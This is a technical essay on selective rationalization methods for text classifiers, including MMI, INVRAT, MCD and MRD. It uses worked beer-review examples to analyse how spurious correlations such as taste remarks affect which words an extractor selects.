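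A classifier can violate the first equation in two ways. R can contain taste words, which anyone who reads the rationale can see. R can also contain only causal words whose selection depends on the taste. Suppose that, with the same extractor, the predictor learns that "clear amber" means a good rating and "lasting head" a bad one. Changing the taste remarks then reverses the prediction, but a person checking the rationale would find nothing wrong, since every selected word describes how the beer looks.

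MMI can encourage this. The predictor can infer the taste remarks from the choice between the two phrases, so the choice adds as much information as the taste remarks themselves. In the original graph, this is zero bits if the predictor reads the appearance remarks perfectly and 0.05 bits if it misreads one in ten. If the opinion came before the text, it is 0.12 bits.

Liu and colleagues say a major advantage of the framework is that unselected words are guaranteed to contribute nothing to the prediction. This is true of the predictor alone, which receives only the selected words. But the extractor processes every word, and its selection can carry information about the unselected ones to the predictor, so the guarantee doesn't hold for the two networks together.

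### Complete and necessary rationales

Invariance is easy to achieve with a useless rationale. An extractor that always selects "Brown bottle" is invariant to taste. Two further demands are that the rationale contain all the causal words (completeness) and that changing it would change the label (necessity). These can come apart. Suppose the annotator gives a good rating only if both the colour and the head are good, and compare extractors that always select the same part of the review:

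| Selected words | Unaffected by taste | All causal words | Reversing them changes the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "clear amber", "lasting head" | yes | yes | yes |
| the whole review | no | yes | yes |
| "clear amber" | yes | no | yes |
| "Brown bottle" | yes | no | no |
| "all honey and malt" | no | no | no |

The phrase "clear amber" is necessary for the good rating, since a murky brown beer would get a bad one, but it is only half of the reason.

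Some researchers define completeness by how well the unselected words predict the label. According to *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review of the field, the words outside a good rationale should not be enough to predict the correct label. This requirement conflicts with invariance when a spurious correlation is present. When all the appearance remarks are removed, the taste remarks still predict the beer's rating correctly 75.6% of the time, and the only way to prevent this is to move them into the rationale. Chang and colleagues point out the same problem in an earlier method, which trains an extra predictor on the unselected words and rewards the extractor when that predictor fails. On film reviews with misleading punctuation added, the method would have to select all the punctuation.

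### Keeping spurious words out of the rationale

Chang and colleagues' method, INVRAT, requires data from several environments, which are groups of texts in which the mix of features differs but the causal words predict the label in the same way. A rationale R passes if knowing the environment E does not help to predict the label Y once R is known, that is, if Y is independent of E given R.

In the beer example, the brand could serve as the environment. The appearance remarks satisfy the condition because they predict the rating equally well for both kinds of brand, while the taste remarks don't, because the rating still depends on the brand once they are known. The two together also satisfy it, because the taste remarks add nothing once the appearance remarks are known. The condition therefore stops the extractor from replacing appearance words with taste words, but only the length limit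 stops it from adding taste words.

INVRAT enforces the condition with a second predictor that sees both the rationale and the environment. If L is the loss of the ordinary predictor and L_E the loss of the second one, the extractor minimises

L + λ h(L − L_E)

where h is an increasing function. With taste remarks as the rationale, learning the brand reduces the lowest possible loss from 0.80 to 0.68 bits, so the extractor pays a penalty. With appearance remarks, the loss is 0.47 bits either way.

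In principle, the environments need not differ much. In Chang and colleagues' example, smell remarks, palate remarks and the overall verdict all predicted the smell rating equally well. Raising the share of beers with good smell remarks from 50% to 60% leaves those remarks 90% reliable, but a favourable verdict becomes 92.6% reliable and an unfavourable one 86.7%. This difference is enough to show that the verdict is not causal. Chang and colleagues also prove that, under their graph, using only the causal words gives the lowest loss in the worst possible new environment.

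This assumes that the causal words predict the label equally well everywhere. The assumption fails if annotators favour reputable brands. It also fails in the anti-causal beer graph, where positive remarks about appearance come with a good rating 99% of the time for reputable brands and 50% of the time for others. INVRAT would then penalise the appearance words themselves.

In the film experiment, Chang and colleagues planted a comma or a full stop at the start of each sentence. The mark matched the rating 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other, but only 10% and 30% of the time in the test data. Lei and colleagues' method selected the planted punctuation in 78% of test reviews and reached 72% accuracy, while INVRAT never selected it and reached 87%. INVRAT clearly succeeded here, but the training environments differed in exactly the correlation it was supposed to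 detect.

The beer reviews were not already divided into environments. Chang and colleagues suggested brand as a possible environment but grouped the reviews by how well the other aspects' ratings predicted the target rating. This makes the environment depend on the label, which their graph does not allow. In an extreme version, the reviews are split by whether the taste remarks agree with the appearance rating. In the original beer graph, good appearance remarks then go with a good rating 98% of the time when the two agree, but only 66% of the time when they disagree. The appearance remarks would fail the test although they are the only cause of the rating. The error was probably smaller in the actual experiment, because Chang and colleagues compared two neighbouring groups that both had high agreement. INVRAT still found far more of the right words than MMI did.

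Liu and colleagues object that dividing the data requires knowing enough about the spurious features, and that it exposes only a limited set of them. They similarly object that datasets seldom record the confounders needed for back-door adjustment, the method they say Inter_RAT uses. Yue and colleagues introduced Inter_RAT in 2023 in *Interventional Rationalization*.

Adjusting for a perfect record of the brand would remove any benefit from selecting taste words. If the record is wrong one time in ten, as estimated confounders may well be, taste words still appear to carry about 0.07 bits, compared with 0.20 without adjustment, so the benefit is smaller but not zero.

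Counterfactual examples can remove the correlation even when the brand isn't recorded. *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (Plyler, Green and Chi, 2021) applies this approach to rationales, using pretrained models to augment the training data. Once each beer review is paired with a copy edited to flip its label, the taste remarks no longer predict the rating. Selecting taste words therefore no longer helps under MMI, even if the predictor sometimes gets the appearance remarks wrong.

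It is hard to know which words to edit, because the causal words are what the extractor is supposed to find. If a program edits whatever the extractor currently selects, an early mistake can become permanent. Suppose the extractor selects taste words, and the program reverses those and the rating. The taste remarks then match the rating 75.6% of the time in both the originals and the copies. The appearance remarks match it 90% of the time in the originals but only 10% in the copies, so in the combined data they carry no information about the rating.

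### Selecting words that would change the label

INVRAT, adjustment and augmentation try to keep spurious words out. *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (2023) also requires a rationale to be necessary, in a method known as causal rationalization. It builds on *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021), which, like Joshi and colleagues, scores features by their probability of sufficiency (PS) and probability of necessity (PN). For a rationale r in a text x with label y, these become

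PS = P(Y(R = r) = y | R ≠ r, Y ≠ y, X = x)

PN = P(Y(R ≠ r) ≠ y | R = r, Y = y, X = x)

Y(R = r) is the label that would result if the rationale were r. A spurious rationale should have a low probability of sufficiency (PS), and a good one should have both a high PS and a high probability of necessity (PN).

*Towards Trustworthy Explanation* then defines a combined probability of necessity and sufficiency for each selected word, given the other selections. Scoring single words can miss causes that duplicate each other. If either a good colour or a good head is enough for a good rating, changing only "clear amber" or only "lasting head" leaves the rating good. Neither phrase is necessary by itself, although reversing both would change the rating.

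It is also unclear whose label these definitions describe. They hold the text x fixed and vary only which words are selected, but an annotator who reads the whole review gives the same rating whichever words a program selects. Y(R = r) therefore makes most sense as the label that a person or model would give after seeing only the selected words. If a trained predictor supplies that label, spurious words look necessary whenever the predictor relies on them, which is also a problem with Zhou and Zhu's method.

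### Including every causal word

In 2023, Liu and colleagues aimed for completeness with a criterion called minimum conditional dependence (MCD). It requires that the unselected words, X−R, give no further information about the label once the selected words are known. This avoids the conflict between completeness and invariance. In the beer review, the taste remarks predict the rating but add no information about it once the appearance remarks are known, so the rationale can omit them.

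Their argument has three steps:

1. If R d-separates X−R from Y, then R contains every direct cause of Y in the text. A direct cause outside R would have a one-arrow path to Y, with no variable in between that could block it.
2. Assume that the label causes nothing in the text. Then, if R contains every direct cause, it d-separates X−R from Y. Any path from an unselected word must enter Y through one of its direct causes, and R contains that cause and so blocks the path.
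3. Under that assumption, R therefore contains all the direct causes exactly when it d-separates X−R from Y.

The theorem doesn't exclude spurious words, because a rationale consisting of the whole review also meets its condition. Liu and colleagues rely on a length penalty to exclude them, which pushes the share of selected words towards a chosen target. People marked 18.5% of the words in the test reviews as relevant to appearance. If the target is 30%, more than a third of the selected words have to be ones that people didn't mark, however well the extractor has learned.

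Step 2 also requires the direct causes of the label to be in the text. If some annotators recognised the brand and rated the beer by its reputation, the path S ← U → Y would stay open whatever words R contained. Liu and colleagues overlook this because their proof assumes that any direct cause of Y on such a path is part of the text.

The stated assumption, that the label causes nothing in the text, is more doubtful for these data. Liu and colleagues defend it by arguing that annotators label most datasets after the texts are collected, but they name exceptions, such as images that people edit to match a label. Beer reviews may be another exception, since the reviewers supply both the ratings and the text. The assumption rules out the arrow from the rating to the overall verdict in Chang and colleagues' graph. In the anti-causal beer graph, the taste remarks add 0.12 bits of information to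 the appearance remarks, so MCD would require the extractor to select both.

To measure dependence, Liu and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL, which is zero only when two distributions are the same. They compare the label distribution given the whole text with the one given the rationale:

choose R to minimise D_KL( P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | R) )

In the beer example, the average divergence is zero for the appearance remarks, 0.33 bits for the taste remarks and 0.53 bits for the bottle. These are the amounts of information each rationale leaves out. In general,

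average D_KL = I(Y; X) − I(Y; R)

The choice of rationale doesn't affect I(Y; X), so minimising this divergence is the same as maximising I(Y; R). If both networks were perfect, this version of MCD would therefore select the same words as MMI, although Liu and colleagues present MCD as an alternative.

The difference must therefore come from training. In MCD, the predictor learns to predict the label from both whole reviews and rationales. The extractor then learns only to bring the two predictions closer together, while the predictor stays fixed. This predictor has been trained on the appearance remarks even if the extractor has so far selected only taste words, which makes it easier for the extractor to switch to the appearance remarks. This fits Liu and colleagues' report that MCD trains faster because it avoids many local optima. On beer reviews with the correlations left in, MCD improved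 the F1 score for the selected words, which combines precision and recall, by more than 10 points over the best earlier method in three of nine settings.

But the full-text predictor can itself rely on spurious features. If it misinterprets the appearance remarks one time in ten, it will also use the taste remarks to compensate for those errors, and the extractor can match its predictions only by selecting taste words too. Liu and colleagues' 2024 criterion, maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD), instead evaluates the text that remains after the rationale is removed.

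### Correlations that the extractor creates

The methods so far deal with correlations already in the data, but the extractor can also create one. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an extractor selects a dash from every negative review and never from a positive one, so the predictor only needs to check for a dash. Earlier researchers called this degeneration. It is an extreme case of the extractor's choice of words carrying information about the label.

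Liu and colleagues tested MCD in 2023. They first trained an extractor to select the opening word of positive reviews and skip it in negative ones, stopping when its choice matched the label about 75% of the time. They then trained the extractor and the classifier on palate ratings as usual. Lei and colleagues' method reached 87.6% accuracy, but its F1 for the selected words was only 8.8. MCD's F1 was 63.1, close to its score with a less biased starting point.

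Liu, Niu and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) that this can happen without any such preparation, even in clean data. Half of the reviews that mention a brown bottle have a good appearance rating. Suppose the extractor, which takes the whole review as input, selects "Brown bottle" in 80% of these reviews when the rating is good and 20% when it is not. Then 80% of the "Brown bottle" rationales passed to the predictor come from well-rated reviews. The phrase was plain noise in the full reviews, but it is predictive in the rationales because the extractor's choice depends on the rest of the review. The predictor learns this correlation, and training then pushes the extractor to strengthen it.

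Liu and colleagues trained an extractor to select about 10% of each review, without rewarding it for helping a predictor. A predictor trained on these more or less random words still reached about 95% accuracy on the smell ratings in the training data. A predictor trained on whole reviews scored only about 58% on the same words, so these words seem to contain little real information about smell.

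I don't think this experiment shows that a predictor will exploit the extractor's choices. The first predictor did much worse on validation reviews than on training reviews, although the same extractor selected the words in both. A correlation created by the extractor should carry over to new reviews, so the high training accuracy looks more like memorisation. The experiment with the opening word is better evidence for the claim.

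Liu and colleagues (2025) look for such correlations during training by adding a third network, called an attacker, which selects words from each review that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats "Brown bottle" as a sign of a good rating, the attacker can select that phrase from a badly rated review, but if the predictor relies on praise for the beer's looks, the attacker will rarely find any there. In alternate steps, the predictor learns to give both labels a probability of 0.5 when given the attacker's words.

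The attacker succeeded very often against Lei and colleagues' method on all three beer aspects. With the extra training, the attacker's success rate fell to around 50%, about chance. But the high initial rate doesn't prove that the predictor had learned meaningless patterns. A review with a bad appearance rating may still contain some praise for the beer's looks, and the "clean" data are Lei and colleagues' selected reviews, in which aspect ratings are less correlated but not necessarily independent.

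Adding the attacker to Lei and colleagues' method improved the rationales, raising F1 in all nine beer settings by 0.9 to 9.0 points and in all three hotel settings by 4.6 to 13.6 points. Liu and colleagues used a single random seed for all the text experiments, so the smallest gains may be chance, but the consistent improvement across settings is more convincing.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from 2024, on the same labels and asked it for rationales. Its F1 for smell was 59.8, against 66.6 for Lei and colleagues' method with the attacker at a rationale length of about 10%. For hotel service, Llama scored higher, with 53.3 against 47.1 for the smaller networks. Llama's rationales had no fixed length, so these comparisons are rough.

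Liu and colleagues suggest that the attacker also helps with spurious features. If a badly rated beer has a wonderful taste, the attacker may select the praise for the taste, and the predictor will learn to treat it as neutral. Their own analysis suggests that this effect is weak. Let P₁ be the share of well-rated reviews that contain a phrase and P₂ the share of badly rated ones. If the extractor selects the phrase whenever it occurs in a well-rated review, and the attacker whenever it occurs in a badly rated one, the predictor's probability of a good rating after seeing the phrase settles at

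1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

They use this formula to show that the attacker does not stop the predictor from learning genuine causal words. The probability is 0.95 for praise of the beer's looks, which occurs in 90% of well-rated reviews and 10% of the others. It is 0.75 for a full stop, which occurs in nearly every review, and 0.88 for praise of the taste, which occurs in 75.6% of well-rated reviews and 24.4% of the others. The attacker makes full stops much less attractive than genuine causal words but leaves taste words almost as attractive as before.

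## Are spurious features equivalent to plain noise?

Unlike a remark about the bottle, praise for a beer's taste predicts the appearance rating, so the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion leads the extractor to favour taste words. In 2024, Liu and colleagues proposed a criterion based on the effect of deleting words, which gives taste words no advantage over words about the bottle. As long as the remarks about appearance stay in the review, deleting those about taste or the bottle does not change how predictable the rating is. In this sense spurious features are equivalent to plain noise, although they carry information when read alone.

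### Why penalties are hard to tune

INVRAT and similar methods keep MMI and add a penalty for spurious features:

L(R) = L_MMI(R) + λ L_penalty(R)

Take L_MMI to be the lowest cross-entropy loss a predictor can reach. In the beer example this is 0.47 bits from the appearance remarks, 0.80 from the taste remarks and 1 from the bottle. Suppose the penalty is 1 bit for taste remarks and zero for the other two. The total loss is then:

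| λ | Appearance | Taste | Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 1.80 | 1 |

The appearance remarks have the lowest loss in every row, so λ doesn't change which rationale is best, but it does change which switches lower the loss during training. With λ = 0.1, an extractor that selects the bottle can lower its loss by switching to taste words, and with λ = 1, the reverse switch lowers the loss. Liu and colleagues argue that training is simplest at the balance point, here about 0.2, where an extractor that selects either one can lower its loss only by switching to the appearance remarks. But the balance point depends on how well taste predicts the rating, which a developer rarely knows in advance.

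This argument is qualitative, and the two mistakes are probably not equally bad. An extractor that moves to the bottle can still improve by moving on to the appearance remarks, while one that moves to taste words may get stuck there.

The argument also assumes that the penalty is smaller for plain noise than for spurious features, which need not be true of INVRAT. Its penalty depends on how much the loss would fall if the predictor also knew the environment. If the environments are the two kinds of brand, the loss falls by 0.12 bits for taste remarks and by 0.32 bits for the bottle, because someone who has read only about the bottle learns more from being told the brand. Raising λ then makes taste words even more attractive relative to the bottle, so no value of λ makes the two equally attractive. The penalty for the bottle is zero only if good ratings are equally common in every environment.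 This supports Liu and colleagues' conclusion that penalties are hard to tune, though for a different reason.

### Judging words by what their removal changes

Liu and colleagues' alternative rests on three premises about the beer graph, S ← U → C → Y:

1. The causal features d-separate everything else from the label, so P(Y | C, S, N) = P(Y | C).
2. Removing S or N therefore leaves the label's distribution given the remaining text unchanged.
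3. Removing C changes it.

For example, if a review praises both the looks and the taste, the probability of a good appearance rating is 0.9. It is still 0.9 without the bottle or without the taste remarks, but it falls to 0.756 without the appearance remarks.

The third premise doesn't follow from the graph, since an open path doesn't guarantee dependence. If taste and appearance remarks always agreed, a reader could infer one from the other, and removing the appearance remarks would change nothing.

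Given the premises, a criterion that scores a rationale by the effect of removing it will score S and N alike. This is the maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD) criterion:

choose R to maximise D_KL( P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | X−R) )

Two of the paper's equations put the reduced text first in this divergence, while the introduction, the training objective and the code put the whole text first, as above. Either version is zero exactly when the removal changes nothing, so the argument works for both, but their values differ. Removing the appearance remarks gives an average divergence of 0.33 bits in the direction used for training and 0.42 bits in the other.

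### How training works

Nobody knows the true distributions P(Y | X) and P(Y | X−R), so Liu and colleagues estimate both with a predictor. For each batch of reviews, training proceeds as follows:

1. The extractor selects R, and the program sets the selected words to zero to obtain X−R.
2. The predictor learns to predict the label from the whole review and from X−R. This step adjusts the extractor only for the length and continuity of its selection.
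3. The program freezes the predictor and runs the extractor again. The extractor then learns to make the predictor's two outputs differ as much as possible, again subject to the limits on length and continuity.

In symbols, where p is the predictor, CE the cross-entropy loss and Ω the limits on length and continuity, the predictor minimises

CE(Y, p(X)) + CE(Y, p(X−R))

and the extractor minimises

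−D_KL( p(X) ‖ p(X−R) ) + Ω

The predictor is therefore trained to recover the rating from whatever remains, while the extractor is trained to leave it as little evidence as possible. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) had already trained an extractor against a predictor that reads the unselected words, but it also kept the usual predictor that reads the rationale. Liu and colleagues point out that such methods still have to balance several objectives, and that these methods use the unselected words to make rationales more complete, not to find causes.

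MRD selects a rationale but never trains its predictor on it. In Lei and colleagues' framework, the final prediction uses only the selected words. A developer who wants a classifier like that from MRD has to train another network on the words MRD selects.

### The criterion in bits

Averaged over all texts, the divergence has a simple meaning. For one text, D_KL is the average logarithm of P(Y | X) / P(Y | X−R), with Y drawn from P(Y | X). Averaging over texts as well gives

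average D_KL = H(Y | X−R) − H(Y | X) = I(Y; R | X−R)

which is the information that the rationale adds to the rest of the text. It also equals I(Y; X) − I(Y; X−R), and the choice of rationale doesn't affect I(Y; X). MMI therefore puts as much information as possible into the selected words, while MRD leaves as little as possible in the others.

The two aims sound alike, but they give different values in the beer example:

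| Selected remarks | MMI: I(Y; R) | MRD: I(Y; R given X−R) |
|---|---|---|
| appearance | 0.531 | 0.333 |
| taste | 0.198 | 0 |
| bottle | 0 | 0 |
| taste and bottle | 0.198 | 0 |
| appearance and bottle | 0.531 | 0.333 |
| appearance and taste | 0.531 | 0.531 |

If the extractor can select only one kind of remark, both criteria rank the appearance remarks first, so MRD's advantage is in the search for them. Switching from words about the bottle to taste words gains 0.198 bits under MMI and nothing under MRD. The gain is also 0.198 bits under the minimum conditional dependence (MCD) criterion, which has the same ideal optimum as MMI.

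The last row shows that spurious features are equivalent to plain noise only while the causal features are still in the text. Once the extractor has removed the appearance remarks, the taste remarks are the best remaining evidence about the rating. Removing them as well raises the MRD score from 0.333 to 0.531, while removing the bottle adds nothing. MMI doesn't favour the taste remarks over the bottle, because a perfect reader of the appearance remarks learns nothing more from taste. Liu and colleagues' argument doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the extractor selects exactly one of C, S and N.

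The length target limits the damage, because the appearance remarks are still the best choice if the rationale has room only for them. But Liu and colleagues also test a target of 30% of the text, and people marked only 12.4% of the words in the test reviews as relevant to palate. At that target, more than half of the selected words must come from outside the marked text, and MRD favors filling the space with other aspects over remarks about the bottle. Overlap with the human marking doesn't show this difference, since both kinds of filler count equally as errors.

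### If the rating came before the text

The first premise requires the text to cause the label. If the reviewer already had an opinion of the beer's looks, the graph is S ← U → Y → C, and the appearance remarks don't separate the taste remarks from the rating. With all links at nine in ten, the values become:

| Selected remarks | MMI | MRD |
|---|---|---|
| appearance | 0.531 | 0.333 |
| taste | 0.320 | 0.122 |
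| bottle | 0 | 0 |

Removing the taste remarks now costs 0.12 bits, so they are no longer equivalent to the bottle.

The causal direction is uncertain for the actual beer reviews, because the website's users supplied both the text and the ratings. The dataset also had annotators, but according to *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, they were two hired beer experts who marked which aspect each sentence discusses in 1,000 reviews.

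Some evidence bears on the premise that other remarks add nothing once the appearance remarks are known. *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* tried to recover missing aspect ratings from the text. To do this well, the model had to separate the sentences by aspect and also represent how the aspects are related. This suggests that remarks about taste do add information about the appearance rating. However, the model scored sentences by adding up word weights, so the other aspects may only have compensated for its errors in interpreting the appearance remarks.

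*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reports a result that points the other way. Many beer reviews use headings, so the researchers could cut out the passage between "appearance:" and the next heading and label it with the full review's appearance rating. They report accuracy on these passages as high as the 87.6% they had reached for appearance with full reviews. If taste remarks added much, the model should have been more accurate on full reviews. But the researchers trained the full-review model on 80,000 reviews, about the size of the subsets that Lei and colleagues chose for their weak correlations. If the researchers used such a subset, taste remarks would have helped the model little anyway.

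The best defence of MRD is that it works fairly well even when its premise is false. In the anti-causal graph, the taste remarks have 60% of the value of the appearance remarks under MMI and 37% under MRD. The extractor still gains under MRD by moving from the bottle to the taste remarks, but this gain is smaller, relative to the gain from moving to the appearance remarks, than it is under MMI.

### When the rest of the review gives the rating away

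The effect of removing the appearance remarks depends on whether the taste remarks agree with them. They agree in 82% of reviews, where a reader can infer much the same rating from taste alone, so the divergence is only 0.10 bits. In the other 18% they conflict, and the divergence is 1.40 bits. For example, if the beer looks good but tastes bad, removing the appearance remarks lowers the probability of a good rating from 0.9 to 0.244. About three quarters of MRD's signal therefore comes from the 18% of reviews where the remarks conflict.

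A stronger correlation makes reviews with conflicting taste and appearance remarks rarer. If each kind of remark matched the brand's reputation 99 times in 100, the two would conflict in only 2% of reviews, and the average loss from removing the appearance remarks would be 0.048 bits instead of 0.333. With a signal this weak, random variation between batches could easily hide the difference between causal features and noise.

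MMI would be no better than MRD at telling the two apart. It would give the appearance remarks 0.531 bits and the taste remarks 0.483, a difference of 0.048. That difference equals MRD's value for the appearance remarks, as it does whenever taste adds nothing to them. The signal is weak because too few reviews could distinguish the two, and changing the criterion doesn't supply more. MMI's one advantage is that it still draws the extractor strongly away from the bottle, though often to the wrong place.

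Actual beer reviews are less extreme than links of 99 in 100, which imply a correlation of 0.96 between taste and appearance remarks. The original nine-in-ten links imply a correlation of 0.64. *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* also reports an average correlation of 0.64. That figure is for ratings rather than remarks, but the match suggests that the original numbers are a reasonable guide.

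Repetition within the causal features causes a different problem. Suppose the reviewer praises the clear amber and lasting head at the start and ends with "a beautiful beer to look at". If the two passages always agree, removing only one loses no information. Under MRD, the extractor therefore has to remove both before it gains 0.333 bits. It samples its choices at random during training, but if it currently selects each passage independently in one review in ten, it removes both in only one review in a hundred. Under MMI, either passage alone is worth 0.531 bits, so the extractor can find one easily, but adding the other then gains nothing. MRD's optimum contains both, which makes the rationale more complete, but it may be hard to reach in training.

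*What made you do this?* (2018) offers a way to check how often beer reviews repeat information. Its procedure searches a review for separate groups of words that are each enough for a trained network to reach its decision about the beer's appearance. The threshold for a positive decision is a score of 0.85. If the procedure finds two or more groups, removing only one may leave the decision unchanged.

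Exact repetition is an extreme case, and the problem is weaker when the predictor makes reading errors. Suppose it misreads each of the two passages one time in ten, independently. Removing one passage then loses about 0.08 bits, because the predictor can no longer use it to check the other. Removing both loses 0.25 bits. The loss from removing one passage gives the extractor some basis for starting with either.

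### What the predictor does with missing words

So far the calculations have mostly used true probabilities, but MRD compares the outputs of a trained predictor. If the predictor misreads the appearance remarks one time in ten, removing the taste remarks changes its output by 0.05 bits even in the original graph, and removing the appearance remarks changes it by 0.17. The taste remarks again score higher than remarks about the bottle, but much lower than under MMI, which would give them 0.20 bits and the appearance remarks 0.32.

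A predictor can also use taste when taste adds no information at all. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show how this happens in linear models with more features than training examples. Here is their smallest example in terms of beer. Every beer has a score for colour and one for its head, and

appearance rating = 2 × colour + 2 × head

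taste = colour + head

Anyone who knows the colour and the head learns nothing more from the taste score. Now suppose the training data contain a single beer with a colour of 1 and a head of 0, so its taste score is 1 and its rating is 2. A model can fit this beer with a weight of 2 on colour, or with a weight of 1 on colour and 1 on taste. Standard training methods tend to find the solution with the smallest weights, which is the second one (its squared weights add up to 2 instead of 4), so the model uses taste. Setting either the taste score or the colour to zero lowers its prediction from 2 to 1. A criterion that compared the model's outputs before and after removing a feature would therefore not distinguish taste from colour.

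MRD has a partial remedy, because its predictor also trains on the reduced texts. If the extractor removes the taste score, the predictor must rate the beer 2 both with and without taste. Only a weight of 2 on colour and 0 on taste satisfies this, so removing taste then has no effect.

But if the extractor removes the colour instead, the predictor puts all its weight on taste. Removing the colour then has no effect, so the extractor does better by removing taste. The predictor then moves its weight back to colour, and the cycle starts again. This happens because colour and taste are interchangeable in the training data. Beers with a good colour and a bad taste would stop the cycle, so MRD again depends on examples in which the causal and spurious features disagree.

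The predictor is also trained only on the gaps that the extractor currently makes, so a change in its output after a new kind of removal may reflect an unfamiliar gap rather than lost information. *What made you do this?* replaces randomly chosen words in beer reviews with either an average word vector or a word drawn from the training reviews, and records how much the prediction changes in each case. A developer could run the same check on MRD's predictor. If removing random words changes its output about as much as removing appearance words, the divergence is weak evidence that information was lost.

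Unfamiliar gaps don't always cause harm. If a predictor has always received the appearance remarks and relies on them alone, it may give both ratings a probability of 0.5 when the remarks first disappear, because it hasn't learned to fall back on taste. The measured divergence is then 0.53 bits instead of 0.33, which gives the extractor a stronger training signal in the right direction. Liu and colleagues use one predictor network for both whole and reduced texts to save computation, but they report that two separate networks sometimes do even better.

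MRD also discourages the extractor from signaling the label through its choice of words. MMI rewards such signals, as when the extractor selects a dash only from negative reviews. Under MRD, the predictor's input shows where the selected words were removed. If those gaps reveal the label, they help the predictor get the label right, which reduces the divergence that the extractor is trained to maximize.

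### Words that matter only in combination

Eisenstein's restaurant grammar shows that "plain noise" covers two very different kinds of word. In one of its settings, three quarters of the sentences about pizza are positive, and negation is equally common in positive and negative sentences. The table compares what each part reveals when read alone with what its removal costs, in bits:

| Part of the sentence | Read alone | Removed |
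|---|---|---|
| the dish | 0.19 | 0 |
| negated or plain verb | 0 | 0.81 |
| adjective | 0 | 0.81 |

MMI with a perfect predictor would still select the verb and the adjective if it could select two parts, because together they determine the sentiment. But an extractor that tries one part at a time can improve the MMI objective only by selecting the dish. Under MRD, selecting the verb or the adjective improves the objective from the start, and selecting the dish never does.

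The negated verb counts as plain noise here, but it has a high value under MRD. The features with no value under MRD are those that add nothing to the rest of the text, which include the dish and the brown bottle but not negation. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the equivalence holds for irrelevant features but not for necessary ones. This is a strength of the criterion, but it also means that Liu and colleagues' first premise is narrower than it looks. If N contained every word that is independent of the label, the causal features would not separate N from the label.

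If an extractor removes "not" wherever it occurs but leaves plain verbs alone, the gap still reveals the negation to the predictor. To hide it, the extractor has to remove the whole verb phrase from every sentence, whether or not the sentence contains a negation.

### Noise for a rationale and noise for a prediction

A rationale for an appearance rating should leave out remarks about taste because they don't concern appearance, but it doesn't follow that a classifier should ignore them when predicting the rating. Liu and colleagues come close to claiming that it should when they suggest using extracted rationales as cleaned training data, since a model trained on that data couldn't learn to use the taste remarks.

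Khani and Liang show that removing a spurious feature can reduce accuracy even if the feature adds no information. In the one-beer example, suppose a new beer has a colour of 0, a head of 1 and a true rating of 2. The model without taste predicts 0, because the training beer gave no information about the effect of head. The model with taste predicts 1, because the taste score partly makes up for that gap. But if taste were equal to colour minus head, the model with taste would predict −1, and removing taste would reduce the error. In general, removal reduces accuracy if the feature has a similar relationship to the label in the training data and in the kinds of variation that the training data miss. Khani and Liang also prove that balancing the data so that the feature no longer predicts the label doesn't guarantee that removal will help.

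They tested this on Wikipedia comments, using 17 identity terms such as "gay" and "Chinese" as the spurious feature and only 500 labelled comments for training. Removing the terms lowered overall accuracy at detecting toxicity from 90.1% to 89.0%. But for comments that contain "gay", accuracy fell 40 points on toxic ones and rose 19 points on harmless ones. If the terms were plain noise, removing them shouldn't affect toxic and harmless comments so differently.

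The terms also made the model fragile. Its accuracy with the terms was 74.9% when a comment counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly whichever identity term it contained. Khani and Liang kept some of the benefit without the fragility by using the model trained with the terms to label many unlabelled comments, then training a second model on all the comments with the terms hidden. The second model reached 89.6% accuracy. They attribute part of the remaining loss to the annotators, who had, for instance, labelled "username is gay" as toxic. To that extent, the terms did carry information about the labels. More training data should reduce the accuracy lost by removing the terms, as it did in an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits.

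*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) makes a stronger case for using spurious features. Its method trains a classifier on stable features, which predict the label equally well in every setting. In a new setting, the method uses this classifier's predictions, rather than new labels, to learn how the unstable features relate to the label there.

The anti-causal beer graph shows how this works. Suppose that in a new collection of reviews, praise for the taste goes with a good appearance rating only 18% of the time, instead of 82%. The developer doesn't know this and has no ratings from the new collection. The appearance remarks still give a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 for a good rating, and the method draws a guess Ŷ for each review from that probability. The guesses are right 82% of the time for good ratings (ε₁) and for bad ones (ε₀), which the developer can calculate without new ratings.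 Among reviews that praise the taste, 29.5% of the guesses are "good". The method then corrects for the wrong guesses:

P(Y=1 | S) = (P(Ŷ=1 | S) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1) = (0.295 + 0.82 − 1) / 0.64 = 0.18

This recovers the new correlation exactly. The last step combines the evidence from both kinds of remark:

logit P(Y=1 | C, S) = logit P(Y=1 | C) + logit P(Y=1 | S) − logit P(Y=1)

where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)). For good appearance remarks, this gives the correct probabilities, 0.66 with praise for the taste and 0.98 with criticism, instead of the invariant classifier's 0.9. The better probabilities are worth 0.12 bits per review, but they don't change which rating is more likely, so accuracy stays at 90%.

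Accuracy can improve if the unstable feature predicts the label better than the stable one. In one synthetic test, the stable feature matched the label 75% of the time. The unstable feature matched it 95% and 70% of the time in two training sets but only 10% in the test set. On the test set, ordinary training reached 9.9% accuracy and a method that uses only stable features reached 74.9%. The adaptive method reached 89.2%, because a feature that is wrong 90% of the time predicts the label well once the classifier reverses it.

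The method assumes that the stable and unstable features are independent once the label is known. This holds in the anti-causal beer graph, where Liu and colleagues' first premise fails. In the original graph their premise holds but the independence doesn't, because the brand still links taste and appearance among beers with the same rating. Taste remarks add no information for prediction there, and using the method anyway would make predictions worse. If a review praises the looks, the correct probability of a good rating is 0.9, but the method would give 0.99 if the review also praises the taste and 0.5 if it criticizes the taste. A developer therefore has to know which graph applies before deciding whether spurious features are noise for prediction.

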